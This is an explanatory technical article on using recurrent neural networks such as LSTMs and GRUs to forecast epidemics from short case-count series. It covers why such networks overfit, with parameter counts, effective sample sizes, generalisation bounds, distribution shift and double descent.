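# Recurrent neural networks for epidemic forecasting with scarce data, and the problem of overfitting

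## What epidemic forecasters predict and how recurrent networks work

Epidemic forecasting uses surveillance data to estimate how many cases, hospital admissions or deaths an infectious disease will cause over the coming days or weeks. A recurrent neural network (RNN) is a machine-learning model that reads a sequence one step at a time and carries a running summary, the hidden state, from each step to the next. Daily case counts are a sequence, so RNNs were an obvious choice for forecasting them, and from early 2020 many researchers trained RNNs on COVID-19 counts, usually a type called long short-term memory (LSTM). At that time the counts covered only weeks or months. With so few observations, a flexible model can reproduce its training data closely and still forecast badly, a problem called overfitting.

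### Targets, horizons and the length of the series

Lauer, Brown and Reich (2020), in *Infectious Disease Forecasting for Public Health*, define a forecast as a quantitative statement about something not yet observed, conditional on the data observed so far. Every forecast therefore has an origin, the last date whose data it may use, and a horizon, the time from the origin to the date being predicted. If $y_t$ is the count in period $t$ and $T$ is the origin, the $k$-step-ahead target is $y_{T+k}$. A step can be a day or a week, so "four steps ahead" may mean four days or four weeks, and readers need to know which to interpret a forecast's error.

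Early COVID-19 papers mostly used daily series of new confirmed cases, deaths, active cases (confirmed cases minus recoveries and deaths) or the cumulative total. Almost any method looks accurate when it forecasts the cumulative total. In a country with a million confirmed cases and 30,000 new ones a day, predicting that tomorrow's total will equal today's gives an error of only about 3%. The European COVID-19 forecast hub, which collects predictions from many research teams, accepts only forecasts of new events per week, according to its guide *Targets and horizons*.

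The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has run an influenza forecasting challenge, FluSight, since 2013 and has supported a COVID-19 Forecast Hub since March 2020, according to CDC's *Behind the Model*. Both collect forecasts of hospital admissions. In the two flu seasons that *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* (2024) covers, teams forecast weekly admissions one to four weeks ahead. Forecasts this far ahead are very uncertain. On December 2, 2026, CDC's *Forecasts of Flu Hospital Admissions* (2026) combined 53 forecasts from 43 groups and predicted 14,200 to 53,300 US flu admissions for the week ending December 19, a range whose upper end is nearly four times its lower end.

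Early COVID-19 networks were trained on short series. *How well can we forecast the COVID-19 pandemic*, by Zhao, Nehil-Puleo and Zhao, used US data from January 22 to April 28, 2020, which gives 98 daily values or 14 weekly ones. The values are also rough. Lauer and colleagues note that weather forecasting has tens of thousands of sensors, whereas disease surveillance typically captures a fraction of cases and often reports them late or revises them. The count for a given week can therefore differ between data vintages, which are versions of the series as it stood on different dates.

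### From a case curve to training examples

A network learns from pairs of an input and a correct answer. To get such pairs out of one series, the modeller slides a window along it. With a look-back window of $L$ values and a horizon of $H$, the pair whose input ends on day $t$ is

$$(y_{t-L+1}, \ldots, y_t) \;\rightarrow\; (y_{t+1}, \ldots, y_{t+H}),$$

and moving $t$ forward by a day gives the next pair. A series of $N$ values holds $N-L-H+1$ of them. Ninety-eight days with $L=14$ and $H=7$ give 78 pairs. Neighbouring pairs share 20 of their 21 values, so the 78 carry far less information than 78 separate outbreaks would. Zhao and colleagues used the smallest window there is, a single day: 82 training days gave them 81 pairs, each matching one day's total with the next day's.

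Modellers tend to choose $L$ by rule of thumb. Hewamalage, Bergmeir and Bandara (2019), in *Recurrent Neural Networks for Time Series Forecasting*, try 1.25 times the horizon and 1.25 times the seasonal period. For daily data with a weekly cycle, the second rule gives about nine days. Very short series may need a smaller window, as *Forecasting Across Time Series Databases using Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017) notes, because each extra day of look-back removes one pair, by the formula above.

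A one-step forecast predicts only $y_{T+1}$. *A review and comparison of strategies for multi-step ahead time series forecasting* (Ben Taieb, Bontempi and colleagues, 2011) describes the main strategies for longer horizons. The recursive strategy trains a one-step model and applies it $H$ times, feeding each forecast back in as if it were an observation. Once the horizon exceeds the look-back window, the input consists entirely of forecasts. Small errors compound, so a model that overstates the daily growth factor by 5% forecasts almost twice the true value after 14 days. The direct strategy trains $H$ separate models, one per day of the horizon, which read only real observations. This stops errors from accumulating, but because the models forecast each day separately, a smooth trend can come out as a broken curve. The multiple-output strategy trains one model that returns all $H$ values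 at once, but it has to use the same structure for every horizon.

Ben Taieb and colleagues tested the strategies on the 111 series of the NN5 forecasting competition (daily cash withdrawals), and the multiple-output approaches did best. They used a kind of nearest-neighbour method, not a neural network, but Hewamalage and colleagues adopted the multiple-output strategy for all their recurrent networks. The review *Forecasting* (2020) treats the choice of strategy as part of model selection.

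Published forecast horizons can be misleading. Zhao and colleagues report predictions over 8 to 10 days, but by their description of the test pairs, the network reads each day's reported total and predicts the next day's, so these are successive one-day forecasts.

### The plain recurrent network and its vanishing gradient

The simplest recurrent network updates its hidden state $h_t$, a list of numbers whose length the modeller picks, from the previous state and the current input $x_t$:

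$$h_t = \sigma(W h_{t-1} + V x_t + b), \qquad \hat{y} = A h_T + c.$$

Here $\sigma(a) = 1/(1+e^{-a})$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The weight matrices $W$ and $V$ and the bias $b$ are the same on every day of the window. After the last day, an output layer with weights $A$ and bias $c$ turns the final state into the forecast $\hat{y}$.

Training starts from random weights, then repeatedly measures the error on the training pairs (usually the mean squared error) and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error. The gradient, which is the derivative of the error with respect to the weights, gives that direction. Backpropagation through time computes the gradient by treating the steps of the window as stacked layers and applying the chain rule from the last step back to the first.

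The trouble lies in the chain rule. For a single hidden unit with recurrent weight $w$, the influence of the state $k$ days back on the final state is

$$\frac{\partial h_T}{\partial h_{T-k}} = \prod_{j=T-k+1}^{T} w\,\sigma'(a_j),$$

where $a_j$ is the sum inside the sigmoid on day $j$. The slope $\sigma'$ never exceeds 1/4. With $w=1$, a state 14 days back therefore reaches the final one with a factor of at most $4^{-14}$, about one part in 268 million, and training can hardly adjust the weights to anything that happened two weeks earlier. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997), in *Long Short-Term Memory*, showed that with sigmoid units the error signal tends to vanish as long as the weights stay below 4 in absolute value. Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio (2012), in *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks*, treat the general case with matrices, and also the opposite failure, in which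 the product explodes. They handle explosions by scaling the gradient down whenever its size passes a threshold.

### The LSTM, gate by gate

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's remedy was a second state, the cell state $C_t$, which passes from step to step by addition. The usual modern form, in the notation of Hewamalage and colleagues, computes at each step:

$$
\begin{aligned}
f_t &= \sigma(W_f h_{t-1} + V_f x_t + b_f) && \text{(forget gate)}\\
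i_t &= \sigma(W_i h_{t-1} + V_i x_t + b_i) && \text{(input gate)}\\
\tilde{C}_t &= \tanh(W_c h_{t-1} + V_c x_t + b_c) && \text{(candidate)}\\
C_t &= f_t \odot C_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tilde{C}_t && \text{(cell state)}\\
o_t &= \sigma(W_o h_{t-1} + V_o x_t + b_o) && \text{(output gate)}\\
h_t &= o_t \odot \tanh(C_t) && \text{(hidden state)}
\end{aligned}
$$

The symbol $\odot$ means element-by-element multiplication, and tanh maps any number into the range from −1 to 1. Each gate contains a number between 0 and 1 for every element of the cell state.

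- The forget gate sets how much of the previous cell state survives: at 1 all of it, at 0 none.
- The candidate is the new content, computed from today's input and yesterday's hidden state, and the input gate sets how much of it enters the cell.
- The output gate sets how much of the cell state shows in the hidden state, which feeds tomorrow's gates and, on the last day, the forecast.

The chain rule now multiplies the error signal by $f_t$ for each day it goes back along the cell state, if we ignore the gates' own dependence on earlier days. With a forget gate of 0.95, about 49% of the signal remains after 14 days.

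The 1997 design had no forget gate and carried the cell state forward with a fixed weight of 1. *Learning to forget* (2000) added the gate because, on a continuous stream of input, the state could otherwise grow without limit until the network broke down. Some variants add peephole connections, which let the gates read the cell state directly. Zhao and colleagues used tanh for the gates, so a gate could turn negative and flip the sign of what the cell held. *LSTM* (Greff, Srivastava and colleagues, 2015) compared eight variants with the standard cell in 5,400 experiments on speech, handwriting and music. None was significantly better, and the forget gate and the output activation function were the standard cell's most critical parts.

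The gated recurrent unit (GRU) is a reduced form that Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder–Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation*, introduced. It has no separate cell state and two gates instead of three:

$$
\begin{aligned}
z_t &= \sigma(W_z h_{t-1} + V_z x_t), \qquad r_t = \sigma(W_r h_{t-1} + V_r x_t),\\
\tilde{h}_t &= \tanh(W(r_t \odot h_{t-1}) + V x_t),\\
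h_t &= z_t \odot h_{t-1} + (1-z_t) \odot \tilde{h}_t.
\end{aligned}
$$

The update gate $z_t$ replaces the LSTM's forget and input gates. It sets the share of the old state that is kept, and the share of new content admitted is $1 - z_t$. (Hewamalage and colleagues instead use $z_t$ for the share of new content.) The reset gate $r_t$ sets how much of the old state enters the candidate state. A GRU has fewer weights than an LSTM with a hidden state of the same size, which matters when data are scarce.

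Gated units are popular, but it is less clear that they help on epidemic data. On music and speech, *Empirical Evaluation of Gated Recurrent Neural Networks on Sequence Modeling* (2014) found that the LSTM and GRU were both clearly better than a plain tanh unit, but neither was clearly better than the other. Hewamalage and colleagues also cite a study of electricity-load forecasting in which the plain unit performed comparably and trained faster. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber built the LSTM to bridge lags of more than 1,000 steps, an ability that is barely needed with a look-back window of one or two weeks.

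### One window through the cell

In this example, the new cases over five days are 100, 120, 150, 60 and 180. The 60 falls on a Sunday, when fewer laboratories report. Dividing the counts by 200 gives inputs of 0.50, 0.60, 0.75, 0.30 and 0.90. The LSTM has a single memory element, and its gate values are invented for illustration.

The cell state starts at 0, so on the first day the forget gate has nothing to act on. A candidate of 0.5 and an input gate of 0.8 put 0.40 into the cell. On the second day, a forget gate of 0.9 keeps 0.36 of that, and an input gate of 0.5 adds half of a candidate of 0.6, for a total of 0.66. On the third day, a candidate of 0.7 and the same gates raise the state to 0.94. The fourth day is a Sunday. If the training data included enough Sundays, a sudden low count after a high hidden state can push the input gate down to 0.1. With a candidate of 0.2 and a forget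 gate of 0.95, the cell state barely changes, falling to 0.92. On the fifth day, the forget and input gates return to 0.9 and 0.5, and a candidate of 0.8 raises the state to 1.23. An output gate of 0.9 then gives a hidden state of 0.76, which an output layer with weight 1.2 and bias 0.05 turns into 0.96, or 192 cases.

The hidden state cannot exceed 1, so this output layer cannot forecast more than 1.25, or 250 cases, however high the real counts climb. Adding units changes this limit but does not remove it, which is a problem when the training data end before a larger wave. Hewamalage and colleagues reduce the problem by subtracting each window's latest trend value from it, so the network works with changes relative to the current level.

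### Fitting, overfitting and regularisation

It is good practice to divide the data into three parts, in date order for a time series. The training data are used to fit the weights, the validation data to choose settings such as the number of hidden units or the length of the look-back window, and the test data, once at the end, to estimate the error on new data. Hewamalage and colleagues validate on the last part of each training series, over a period as long as the forecast horizon, and then refit on the whole series so that the final model includes the most recent values. With only 98 days of data, every part is very small. Zhao and colleagues describe only two parts, with 82 days for training and nine for testing. More elaborate designs, such as rolling-origin evaluation, repeat the test from many dates.

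Overfitting means fitting features of the training data, including noise, that do not recur in new data. Its usual symptom is a large generalisation gap,

$$G = E_{\text{new}} - E_{\text{train}},$$

the error on new data minus the error on the training data. A network that has in effect memorised every Sunday dip and every batch of late reports in one spring can reach a training error near zero and a large $G$. Pereira, Guerin and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting Covid-19 Dynamics in Brazil*, called three months of data a relatively short period for training complex models without overfitting. A large gap is not proof on its own, though. Case counts are non-stationary, meaning that their statistical behaviour changes over time, and a new variant or a lockdown during the test period raises $E_{\text{new}}$ even for a model that has fitted no noise at all.

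Regularisation restrains the fit to shrink the gap. Early stopping ends training when the validation error stops improving. Greff and colleagues stopped after 150 epochs (passes through the training data), or sooner if more than fifteen went by without improvement. This method needs validation data, and a short series leaves little data for this. Dropout sets a random fraction of the units to zero at each training step, so that the network cannot rely on any single unit, and restores them all for forecasting. Weight decay, or an L2 penalty, adds $\lambda \sum w^2$ to the training error and so favours small weights, with $\lambda$ setting the strength. Pascanu and colleagues note that in a recurrent network, a penalty that keeps the recurrent weights small makes stored information die out exponentially.

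### The rivals

ARIMA, short for autoregressive integrated moving average, is the standard statistical method. It differences the series $d$ times to remove trends, then predicts each differenced value $w_t$ from the last $p$ values and the last $q$ forecast errors $\varepsilon$:

$$w_t = c + \sum_{i=1}^{p} \phi_i w_{t-i} + \sum_{j=1}^{q} \theta_j \varepsilon_{t-j} + \varepsilon_t.$$

With $p=d=q=1$, the only parameters to estimate are $\phi_1$, $\theta_1$, the noise variance and perhaps the constant $c$. Hewamalage and colleagues say that traditional methods of this kind work well when data are minimal, and they include the small number of parameters among the methods' features.

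The SIR model, which Kermack and McKendrick proposed, starts from how infection spreads. It moves a population of $N$ people from susceptible ($S$) to infectious ($I$) to recovered ($R$):

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = -\frac{\beta S I}{N}, \qquad \frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{\beta S I}{N} - \gamma I, \qquad \frac{dR}{dt} = \gamma I.$$

The modeller estimates a transmission rate $\beta$, a recovery rate $\gamma$ and the starting values. The equations force a peak once susceptible people run short, so the model can predict a downturn that no past data contain. A network trained only on the rising part of a curve lacks this constraint. But the model relies on the strong assumption that everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, and its forecasts can be badly wrong. Pereira and colleagues cite a study that applied SEIR, which adds an exposed stage, to Italy with parameters from Wuhan. It underestimated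 peak infection rates by a factor of three and substantially overestimated how long the epidemic would last.

The last-value baseline forecasts $\hat{y}_{T+k} = y_T$ for every horizon $k$. For daily counts with a weekly pattern, a seasonal variant repeats the value from seven days earlier. The last-value baseline is identical to an ARIMA model with $d=1$, $p=q=0$ and no constant, and it cannot overfit because it has no parameters. It is hard to beat when counts change slowly. CDC's *COVID-19 Ensemble Forecasts* (2026) listed 3,800 US hospital admissions reported so far for the week ending October 10, 2026, so the last-value forecast for the week ending October 24 was also 3,800. The combined forecast of the contributing models was 3,600, with an interval from 2,500 to 5,800.

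## Why a short epidemic series is easy to overfit

The last-value baseline has no parameters to estimate, while even a tiny LSTM has about a hundred and a 50-unit one has more than ten thousand. In spring 2020, a forecaster had perhaps 100 daily counts to estimate them from. This mismatch is the usual explanation for the overfitting, and it is roughly right but incomplete. One hundred consecutive days of one epidemic contain much less information than 100 independent observations would. Also, neural networks with far more parameters than data points often predict well in other fields, so a large parameter count does not by itself mean that a model will overfit.

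### Counting parameters

An LSTM has four blocks with weights of their own: the forget gate, the input gate, the candidate and the output gate. With $h$ units and $d$ inputs per day, each block has a matrix $W$ with $h^2$ entries, a matrix $V$ with $hd$ entries and a bias vector with $h$ entries. The four blocks together have

$$4(h^2 + hd + h) = 4h(h+d+1)$$

parameters, the same count that *Simplified Gating in Long Short-term Memory (LSTM) Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017) gives. The length of the look-back window does not matter, because the network reuses the same weights every day. An output layer that returns one forecast adds $h$ weights and a bias. If the daily case count is the only input, so that $d=1$, a network with 4 units has $96 + 5 = 101$ parameters, and a network with 50 units has $10{,}400 + 51 = 10{,}451$.

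Other recurrent designs have different parameter counts, but these are still in the thousands. A plain recurrent network has a quarter of the LSTM's recurrent parameters, so 50 units and an output layer have 2,651. For the GRU as implemented in TensorFlow, *A comparative study of different machine learning methods for dissipative quantum dynamics* (2022) gives $3h(h+d+2)$ parameters, which comes to 8,001 for 50 units and an output layer. Some LSTM software uses two bias vectors per block (*Time Series Forecasting Using LSTM Networks*, 2020), which adds 200 parameters to the 50-unit model. A second LSTM layer of 50 units adds 20,200.

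With 100 days of data, the 4-unit network has one more parameter than there are observations, and the 50-unit network has over a hundred times as many parameters as observations. An ARIMA model with $p=d=q=1$ has three or four parameters.

Javid, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *Predictive Analysis of COVID-19 Time-series Data from Johns Hopkins University*, warned that so few training samples per country could cause large networks to overfit severely. They instead used an extreme learning machine, a network with one hidden layer whose weights are random and stay fixed. Training fits only the output weights, with an L2 penalty.

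### Counting observations

With a 14-day look-back window and a 7-day horizon, 100 days give $100-14-7+1 = 80$ training examples. Those examples contain 560 target values, but the targets come from only 86 different days, most of which appear in seven examples. Two examples share no days only if they start at least 21 days apart, so a set of examples with no overlap can contain at most four.

Even counts that do not overlap resemble each other, because today's count is close to yesterday's. Statisticians express the resulting loss as an effective sample size. Suppose that values $k$ days apart have correlation $r^k$, and that a single value has variance $\sigma^2$. The average of $n$ values then has a variance of approximately

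$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{y}) \approx \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\cdot\frac{1+r}{1-r}.$$

An average of $n_{\text{eff}}$ independent values would have variance $\sigma^2/n_{\text{eff}}$. Setting the two equal gives

$$n_{\text{eff}} = n\,\frac{1-r}{1+r}.$$

For $n=100$ and $r=0.95$ the result is about 2.6. (The approximation assumes a long series; the exact sum for 100 days gives 3.2.)

The formula that reduces 100 days of data to about three observations applies to estimating a mean, which is not what an epidemic forecaster needs. Correlation can make other quantities easier to estimate. Take the simple model in which each day's deviation from the average is $r$ times the previous day's plus noise. The standard error of an estimate of $r$ is about $\sqrt{(1-r^2)/n}$, which for $n=100$ is 0.03 if $r=0.95$ and 0.10 if the values are independent. One-day forecasts therefore need little data, but the same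 small uncertainty in $r$ matters much more two weeks ahead. If $r$ may be anywhere from 0.92 to 0.98, the share of today's deviation expected to remain after 14 days is anywhere from 31% to 75%.

In *Risk and cross validation in ridge regression with correlated samples*, Atanasov, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2024) study linear regression with an L2 penalty on data points that are correlated over time. For the stationary processes they consider, correlation does not change the rate at which the error falls as data accumulate. However, generalised cross-validation, a standard formula that estimates the error on new data by scaling up the training error, fails when the samples are strongly correlated, so a modeller who relies on it may choose the wrong penalty.

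Atanasov and colleagues also prove that the expected error is always lower on test points close in time to the training data than on distant ones. If the correlation between points $\tau$ steps apart is $e^{-\tau/100}$, then by their approximation the error five steps after the training data ends is about a tenth of the error far in the future. A small error in the week after the training data ends is therefore weak evidence that the model will forecast the following months well.

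Generalisation bounds, which are theorems that cap the error on new data, count observations differently again. Chen, Li and Zhao (2019), in *On Generalization Bounds of a Family of Recurrent Neural Networks*, prove bounds for plain recurrent networks and LSTMs of the form

$$E_{\text{new}} \le E_{\text{train}} + \tilde{O}\!\left(\frac{\text{complexity}}{\sqrt{m}}\right) + \text{a confidence term},$$

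where $m$ is the number of independent training sequences. Values within a sequence may depend on one another. The complexity term rests on Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of models can match random plus and minus signs, in other words pure noise. For a plain recurrent network it grows with the number of weights.

One country's first wave is one sequence, so $m=1$. The classification version of the theorem bounds a probability of error, and its confidence term is $3\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/2m}$ for a guarantee that holds with probability $1-\delta$. At 95% confidence, this term alone is 4.1 for $m=1$, or 2.0 if we generously treat the four separate 21-day blocks as independent. Both values make the bound useless, because a probability cannot exceed 1. Reducing the term to 0.1 would take about 1,660 independent sequences. The theorem therefore gives no assurance that the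 network will work, but it does not prove that the network will fail, because the bound allows for the worst case. Chen and colleagues describe results of this kind as often very pessimistic, and they call the extension to dependent sequences "largely open".

### One wave contains one peak

Even if the 80 examples were independent, they would all come from the same outbreak, which is a more basic limitation than any in the sample-size calculations above.

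During exponential growth of 10% a day, every window of the series is a scaled copy of every other, and the rule "multiply the last value by 1.1" predicts them all. Many other rules fit equally well. If the data stop at 1,000 cases a day, a curve that levels off at 50,000 is almost indistinguishable from one that never levels off. These rules have nearly the same training error, so the one the network learns depends partly on its random starting weights and on when training stops.

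The SIR model has a similar problem. While nearly everyone is susceptible, infections grow at the rate $\beta-\gamma$, so we can estimate the difference between the two parameters from the early part of a curve, but not their ratio, which determines the height of the peak. With $\beta=0.3$ and $\gamma=0.2$, about 6% of the population is infectious at the peak. With $\beta=0.15$ and $\gamma=0.05$, the early growth is the same, but the peak is 30%. Without outside knowledge of the recovery rate, an SIR forecast of the peak's height can be off by a factor of five.

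If the series continues past the peak, the network has one turning point to learn from. With a 7-day horizon, only seven examples have inputs that end before the peak and targets that include it, and all seven are shifted copies of the same event. Cases may have fallen because of a lockdown, but the network's inputs include only case counts. If cases peaked at 1,000 a day, the network could fit the data by learning that epidemics turn at that level. It would then forecast a decline when a later wave passed 1,000, even if that wave was still accelerating.

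The length of the look-back window also matters. Suppose a count of 800 was followed by 850 while the epidemic was growing and by 750 while it was shrinking. A network with a one-day window receives 800 both times, so the forecast that minimises the squared error is the average, 800. The network has learned to repeat the last value, which the last-value baseline does with far fewer parameters. A longer window lets the network distinguish a rising 800 from a falling one, but the series still contains only one peak to learn from.

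### Noise, weekdays and zeros

A model overfits when it learns noise that will not recur, and surveillance data contain a lot of it. Some of the noise comes from small counts. If cases arrive as independent random events, a daily count with an expected value of 25 typically varies by 5 either way, or 20%, while one with an expected value of 10,000 varies by 1%. Real counts vary more than this because infections cluster and laboratories report in batches.

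Javid and colleagues probably encountered this kind of noise. Their seven-day forecasts of cumulative cases, made with data up to May 4, 2020, were off by an average of 18.2% for France over the last 10 days, compared with 1.1% for Italy. They suggested that the French series was noisy, possibly because of inaccurate daily reports. With data up to May 20, the French error was 1.4%.

Weekday effects recur, so a forecaster should learn them. But one hundred days contain only 14 or 15 Sundays, and some of those may fall on holiday weekends or in weeks when a testing centre opened or closed. A network that receives only case counts must also identify the weekday from the pattern in its input window, and it has little chance of doing so from fewer than seven days. Many modellers avoid the problem by taking a seven-day average, which removes most of the weekly pattern but makes neighbouring values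 correlated. Averages for consecutive days share six of their seven values, so even pure noise has a day-to-day correlation of 0.86 after smoothing.

Zeros and near-zeros at the start of the series can add little useful training data. Suppose an epidemic has fewer than 100 cases a day for five weeks and later peaks at 30,000 a day. Scaling the series to run from 0 to 1 puts every value from those five weeks below 0.0034, which makes them practically constant. A third of the training data may then teach the network only that small values follow small values.

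Squaring the errors makes the imbalance worse. If cases double every week and errors are proportional to the counts, squared errors quadruple every week, and the last seven days make up three quarters of the total training error. Taking logarithms of the counts, as Javid and colleagues did, gives each stage of growth similar weight, but then a change from 1 case to 2 counts as much as a change from 10,000 to 20,000, and the logarithm is undefined for days with no cases.

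### When the future differs from the past

A short series contains too little information about the process that produced it, and in an epidemic that process also changes. *Data-Centric Epidemic Forecasting* (Rodríguez, Kamarthi and colleagues, 2022) lists human behaviour, the dynamics of the pathogen, and weather and environmental conditions among the factors that make epidemics hard to forecast. Policy and testing belong on the list too.

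A new variant or a change in testing can make reported cases grow quickly. Suppose that under current restrictions each infected person infects 0.9 others, with five days between one infection and the next. Cases then fall by about 2% a day. If a variant that spreads 50% more easily takes over, each infected person infects 1.35 others, and cases grow by about 6% a day although nobody has changed their behaviour. Reported cases can also grow while infections stay constant. If the share of infections that laboratories detect rises from 10% to 30% over four weeks, reported cases triple, growing by about 4% a day.

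Machine-learning researchers call such a change distribution shift: the new data come from a different distribution from the training data. Like overfitting, it widens the generalisation gap. Let $E_{\text{same}}$ be the error that the trained network would make on fresh data from the conditions of the training period. The gap then splits into two parts:

$$E_{\text{new}} - E_{\text{train}} = \underbrace{(E_{\text{same}} - E_{\text{train}})}_{\text{overfitting}} + \underbrace{(E_{\text{new}} - E_{\text{same}})}_{\text{distribution shift}}.$$

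Dropout, weight decay or a smaller network can reduce overfitting, but none of them gives the network information about a newly arrived variant. That requires recent data, other inputs or frequent retraining.

One epidemic curve is not enough to measure $E_{\text{same}}$, because spring 2020 happened only once. The last-value baseline cannot overfit, so its error gives a hint. If that error also jumps in the test period, conditions have probably become harder to forecast. If only the network's error jumps, the network has fitted a regularity that did not last, which could be noise or a real feature of the first wave.

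Javid and colleagues used a small network and chose its settings anew each day. The best look-back window, network size and penalty changed as the series grew, which they attributed to the changing behaviour of the data. With data to May 20, the average error for forecasts 14 days ahead was still 33.9% for India, 19.4% for France, 11.3% for the United States and 10.4% for Iran. These are errors in cumulative totals, which make almost any method look more accurate. For China, whose total had nearly stopped growing, the error was 0.1%. A small network and frequent retuning evidently did not remove the difficulty, though these figures don't show how much of the remaining error came from changes in the data's behaviour.

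A theorem by Kuznetsov and Mohri (2018), in *Theory and Algorithms for Forecasting Time Series*, makes the separation between overfitting and shift precise, and it requires neither independent nor stationary data. Slightly simplified, it states that with probability at least $1-\delta$, for every model in the class,

$$\text{expected next loss} \le \sum_{t=1}^{T} q_t\,\text{loss}_t + \mathrm{disc}(q) + M\lVert q\rVert_2\sqrt{2\ln\frac{\mathcal{N}}{\delta}}.$$

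Here $T$ is the number of training examples, $q_t$ is the weight on example $t$, $M$ is the largest possible loss and $\mathcal{N}$ measures the richness of the model class. The sum is the training error. The last term accounts for overfitting and shrinks as data accumulate. The middle term, the discrepancy, is the largest gap, over all models in the class, between a model's expected loss on the next observation and the weighted sum of its expected losses so far.

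The discrepancy measures how much the data's distribution shifts over time, and in general it does not go to zero as the series gets longer. For stationary data, *Rademacher complexity of stationary sequences* (2011) obtains bounds similar in form to those for independent data, and *Foundations of Sequence-to-Sequence Modeling for Time Series* (2018) finds that a related measure of discrepancy is negligible. Change over time is therefore a bigger obstacle to the theory than dependence between days.

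With equal weights on 80 examples, $\lVert q\rVert_2 = 1/\sqrt{80} = 0.11$, so the last term at 95% confidence is 27% of the largest possible loss, even for a class with a single model ($\mathcal{N}=1$). Putting all the weight on the latest 14 examples may well reduce the discrepancy, since recent weeks probably resemble next week more than the first month does, but it raises the last term to 65%. With a long series, the forecaster could discard old data and still have enough left.

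Kuznetsov and Mohri also show that the discrepancy depends on the models, not just on the data. In one of their examples, a number moves up or down by 1 at random and the forecast is $a(x-1)+b(x+1)$, where $x$ is the current value. The discrepancy is zero if $a+b=1$, because the forecast then moves with the current level, but it is generally not zero if $a$ and $b$ are free. This applies fairly directly to epidemics. A network that predicts changes relative to the current level, as Hewamalage and colleagues' networks do, is unaffected if a wave is simply larger than the last one, whereas a network that works with raw counts can fail for that reason. Flexibility therefore makes a model more vulnerable to shift as well as to noise.

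### Can a much larger network escape?

The main objection to this counting comes from modern machine learning. Ben Taieb and Taylor present both sides of the argument in *Commentary on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"*. They were responding to Katsikopoulos and colleagues, who found that a simple recency heuristic forecast influenza better than Google Flu Trends, a machine-learning system.

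The traditional explanation of overfitting splits the expected squared error into irreducible noise, squared bias and variance, where variance is how much the forecast would change if the model were trained on a different sample. Complex models have lower bias than simple rules but higher variance, and on short, noisy series the lower bias does not usually make up for the higher variance. Ben Taieb and Taylor accept this account but point out that it cannot explain why some neural networks fit their training data exactly, including the noise, and still predict new data well.

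In double descent, test error first falls as a model gains parameters, then rises to a peak around the point where the model can just fit the training data exactly, and then falls again. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) traces the phenomenon back at least three decades and notes that it also occurs in linear models and random forests.

We can calculate the effect for linear models. Atanasov and colleagues restate a known formula for the error with independent data. The formula depends only on the number of parameters per example, $q$, if there is no penalty, the inputs have no structure, and we choose the model with the smallest weights whenever many fit the data exactly. The table applies the formula to 80 examples.

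| Parameters | $q$ | Error due to noise (multiples of the noise variance) | Share of the signal missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 40 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 76 | 0.95 | 19 | 0 |
| 160 | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| 10,451 | 131 | 0.008 | 99% |

The error due to noise rises sharply near 80 parameters and then falls almost to zero, so the second descent is real. But noise has little effect on the largest model because that model predicts almost nothing. It spreads what it learns from 80 examples across 10,451 directions, and hardly any of the signal survives. These figures are for a linear model and don't estimate an LSTM's error, but they show that a model can be almost unaffected by noise and still forecast poorly.

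A large model can fit the noise in its training data and still predict well, which researchers call benign overfitting. This requires data with a few strong directions that carry the signal and many weak ones that absorb the noise. Nakakita and Imaizumi (2022), in *Benign Overfitting in Time Series Linear Model with Over-Parameterization*, prove that it can happen with data that are correlated over time, even when the correlation dies out very slowly. Their theorem is the closest support for the objection that overfitting can be harmless, but it assumes a linear model, stationary Gaussian inputs and far more inputs than observations, and the error vanishes only as observations accumulate. A forecaster with one case curve and a 14-day window has 14 inputs and 80 examples, and the series is far from stationary.

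Having few input variables is a problem even without the time dimension. *From Tempered to Benign Overfitting in ReLU Neural Networks* (2023) studies two-layer networks that classify noisy data, and finds that overfitting becomes benign only as the number of input variables grows. With one input variable, overfitting is "tempered", meaning that the error stays bounded but never reaches the best possible value.

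Joshi, Vardi and Srebro (2023), in *Noisy Interpolation Learning with Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks*, studied regression, which is closer to forecasting, and their result is worse. They analysed a two-layer network with one input that passes through every noisy training point using the smallest possible weights. The overfitting is tempered when measured by absolute error but catastrophic when measured by squared error, which grows without limit as the data accumulate. This happens because the network produces a tall spike near each pair of training points whose inputs are almost identical but whose targets differ. Case counts contain many such pairs, since a count of 800 while an epidemic is growing and a count of 800 while it is shrinking are followed by different counts.

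Overfitting is no longer catastrophic if the inputs are evenly spaced, as dates are. This helps forecasters little, because the theorem covers only the error between the first and last training points, and a forecast lies beyond the last one.

Atanasov and colleagues find that correlation between samples softens the peak in the error if the noise is correlated in the same way, and sharpens it if the noise is independent from day to day. Late batches and small-number variation are probably closer to the independent kind. For a penalty-free model with more parameters than examples, independent noise causes about 19 times as much error when the daily correlation is 0.95. At 160 parameters in the table, the error due to noise would rise from 1 to 19.

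Double descent also occurs over training time, when test error falls, rises and falls again as the number of epochs increases. Ben Taieb and Taylor knew of no study of double descent in forecasting, but Assandri, Heshmati and colleagues have since published one, *Deep Double Descent for Time Series Forecasting* (2023). They trained three Transformer models, which use attention instead of recurrence, for up to 1,000 epochs, whereas earlier work had stopped at 10 or fewer. Their nine datasets included weekly US data on influenza-like illness.

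Longer training improved the FEDformer model by an average of 6% in about 62% of the tests and made it about 3% worse in the rest. On the influenza data, its squared error fell at all four horizons, for example from 3.23 to 2.63 at 24 weeks. This is good evidence that stopping early can make a model less accurate than it could be. But the squared error of the other two models, Autoformer and Informer, got worse at three of the four influenza horizons. The experiment also stopped shrinking the learning rate after the fifth epoch, so the gains may not all be due to double descent. The influenza series also covers many seasonal peaks, whereas a COVID-19 series in mid-2020 covered one peak.

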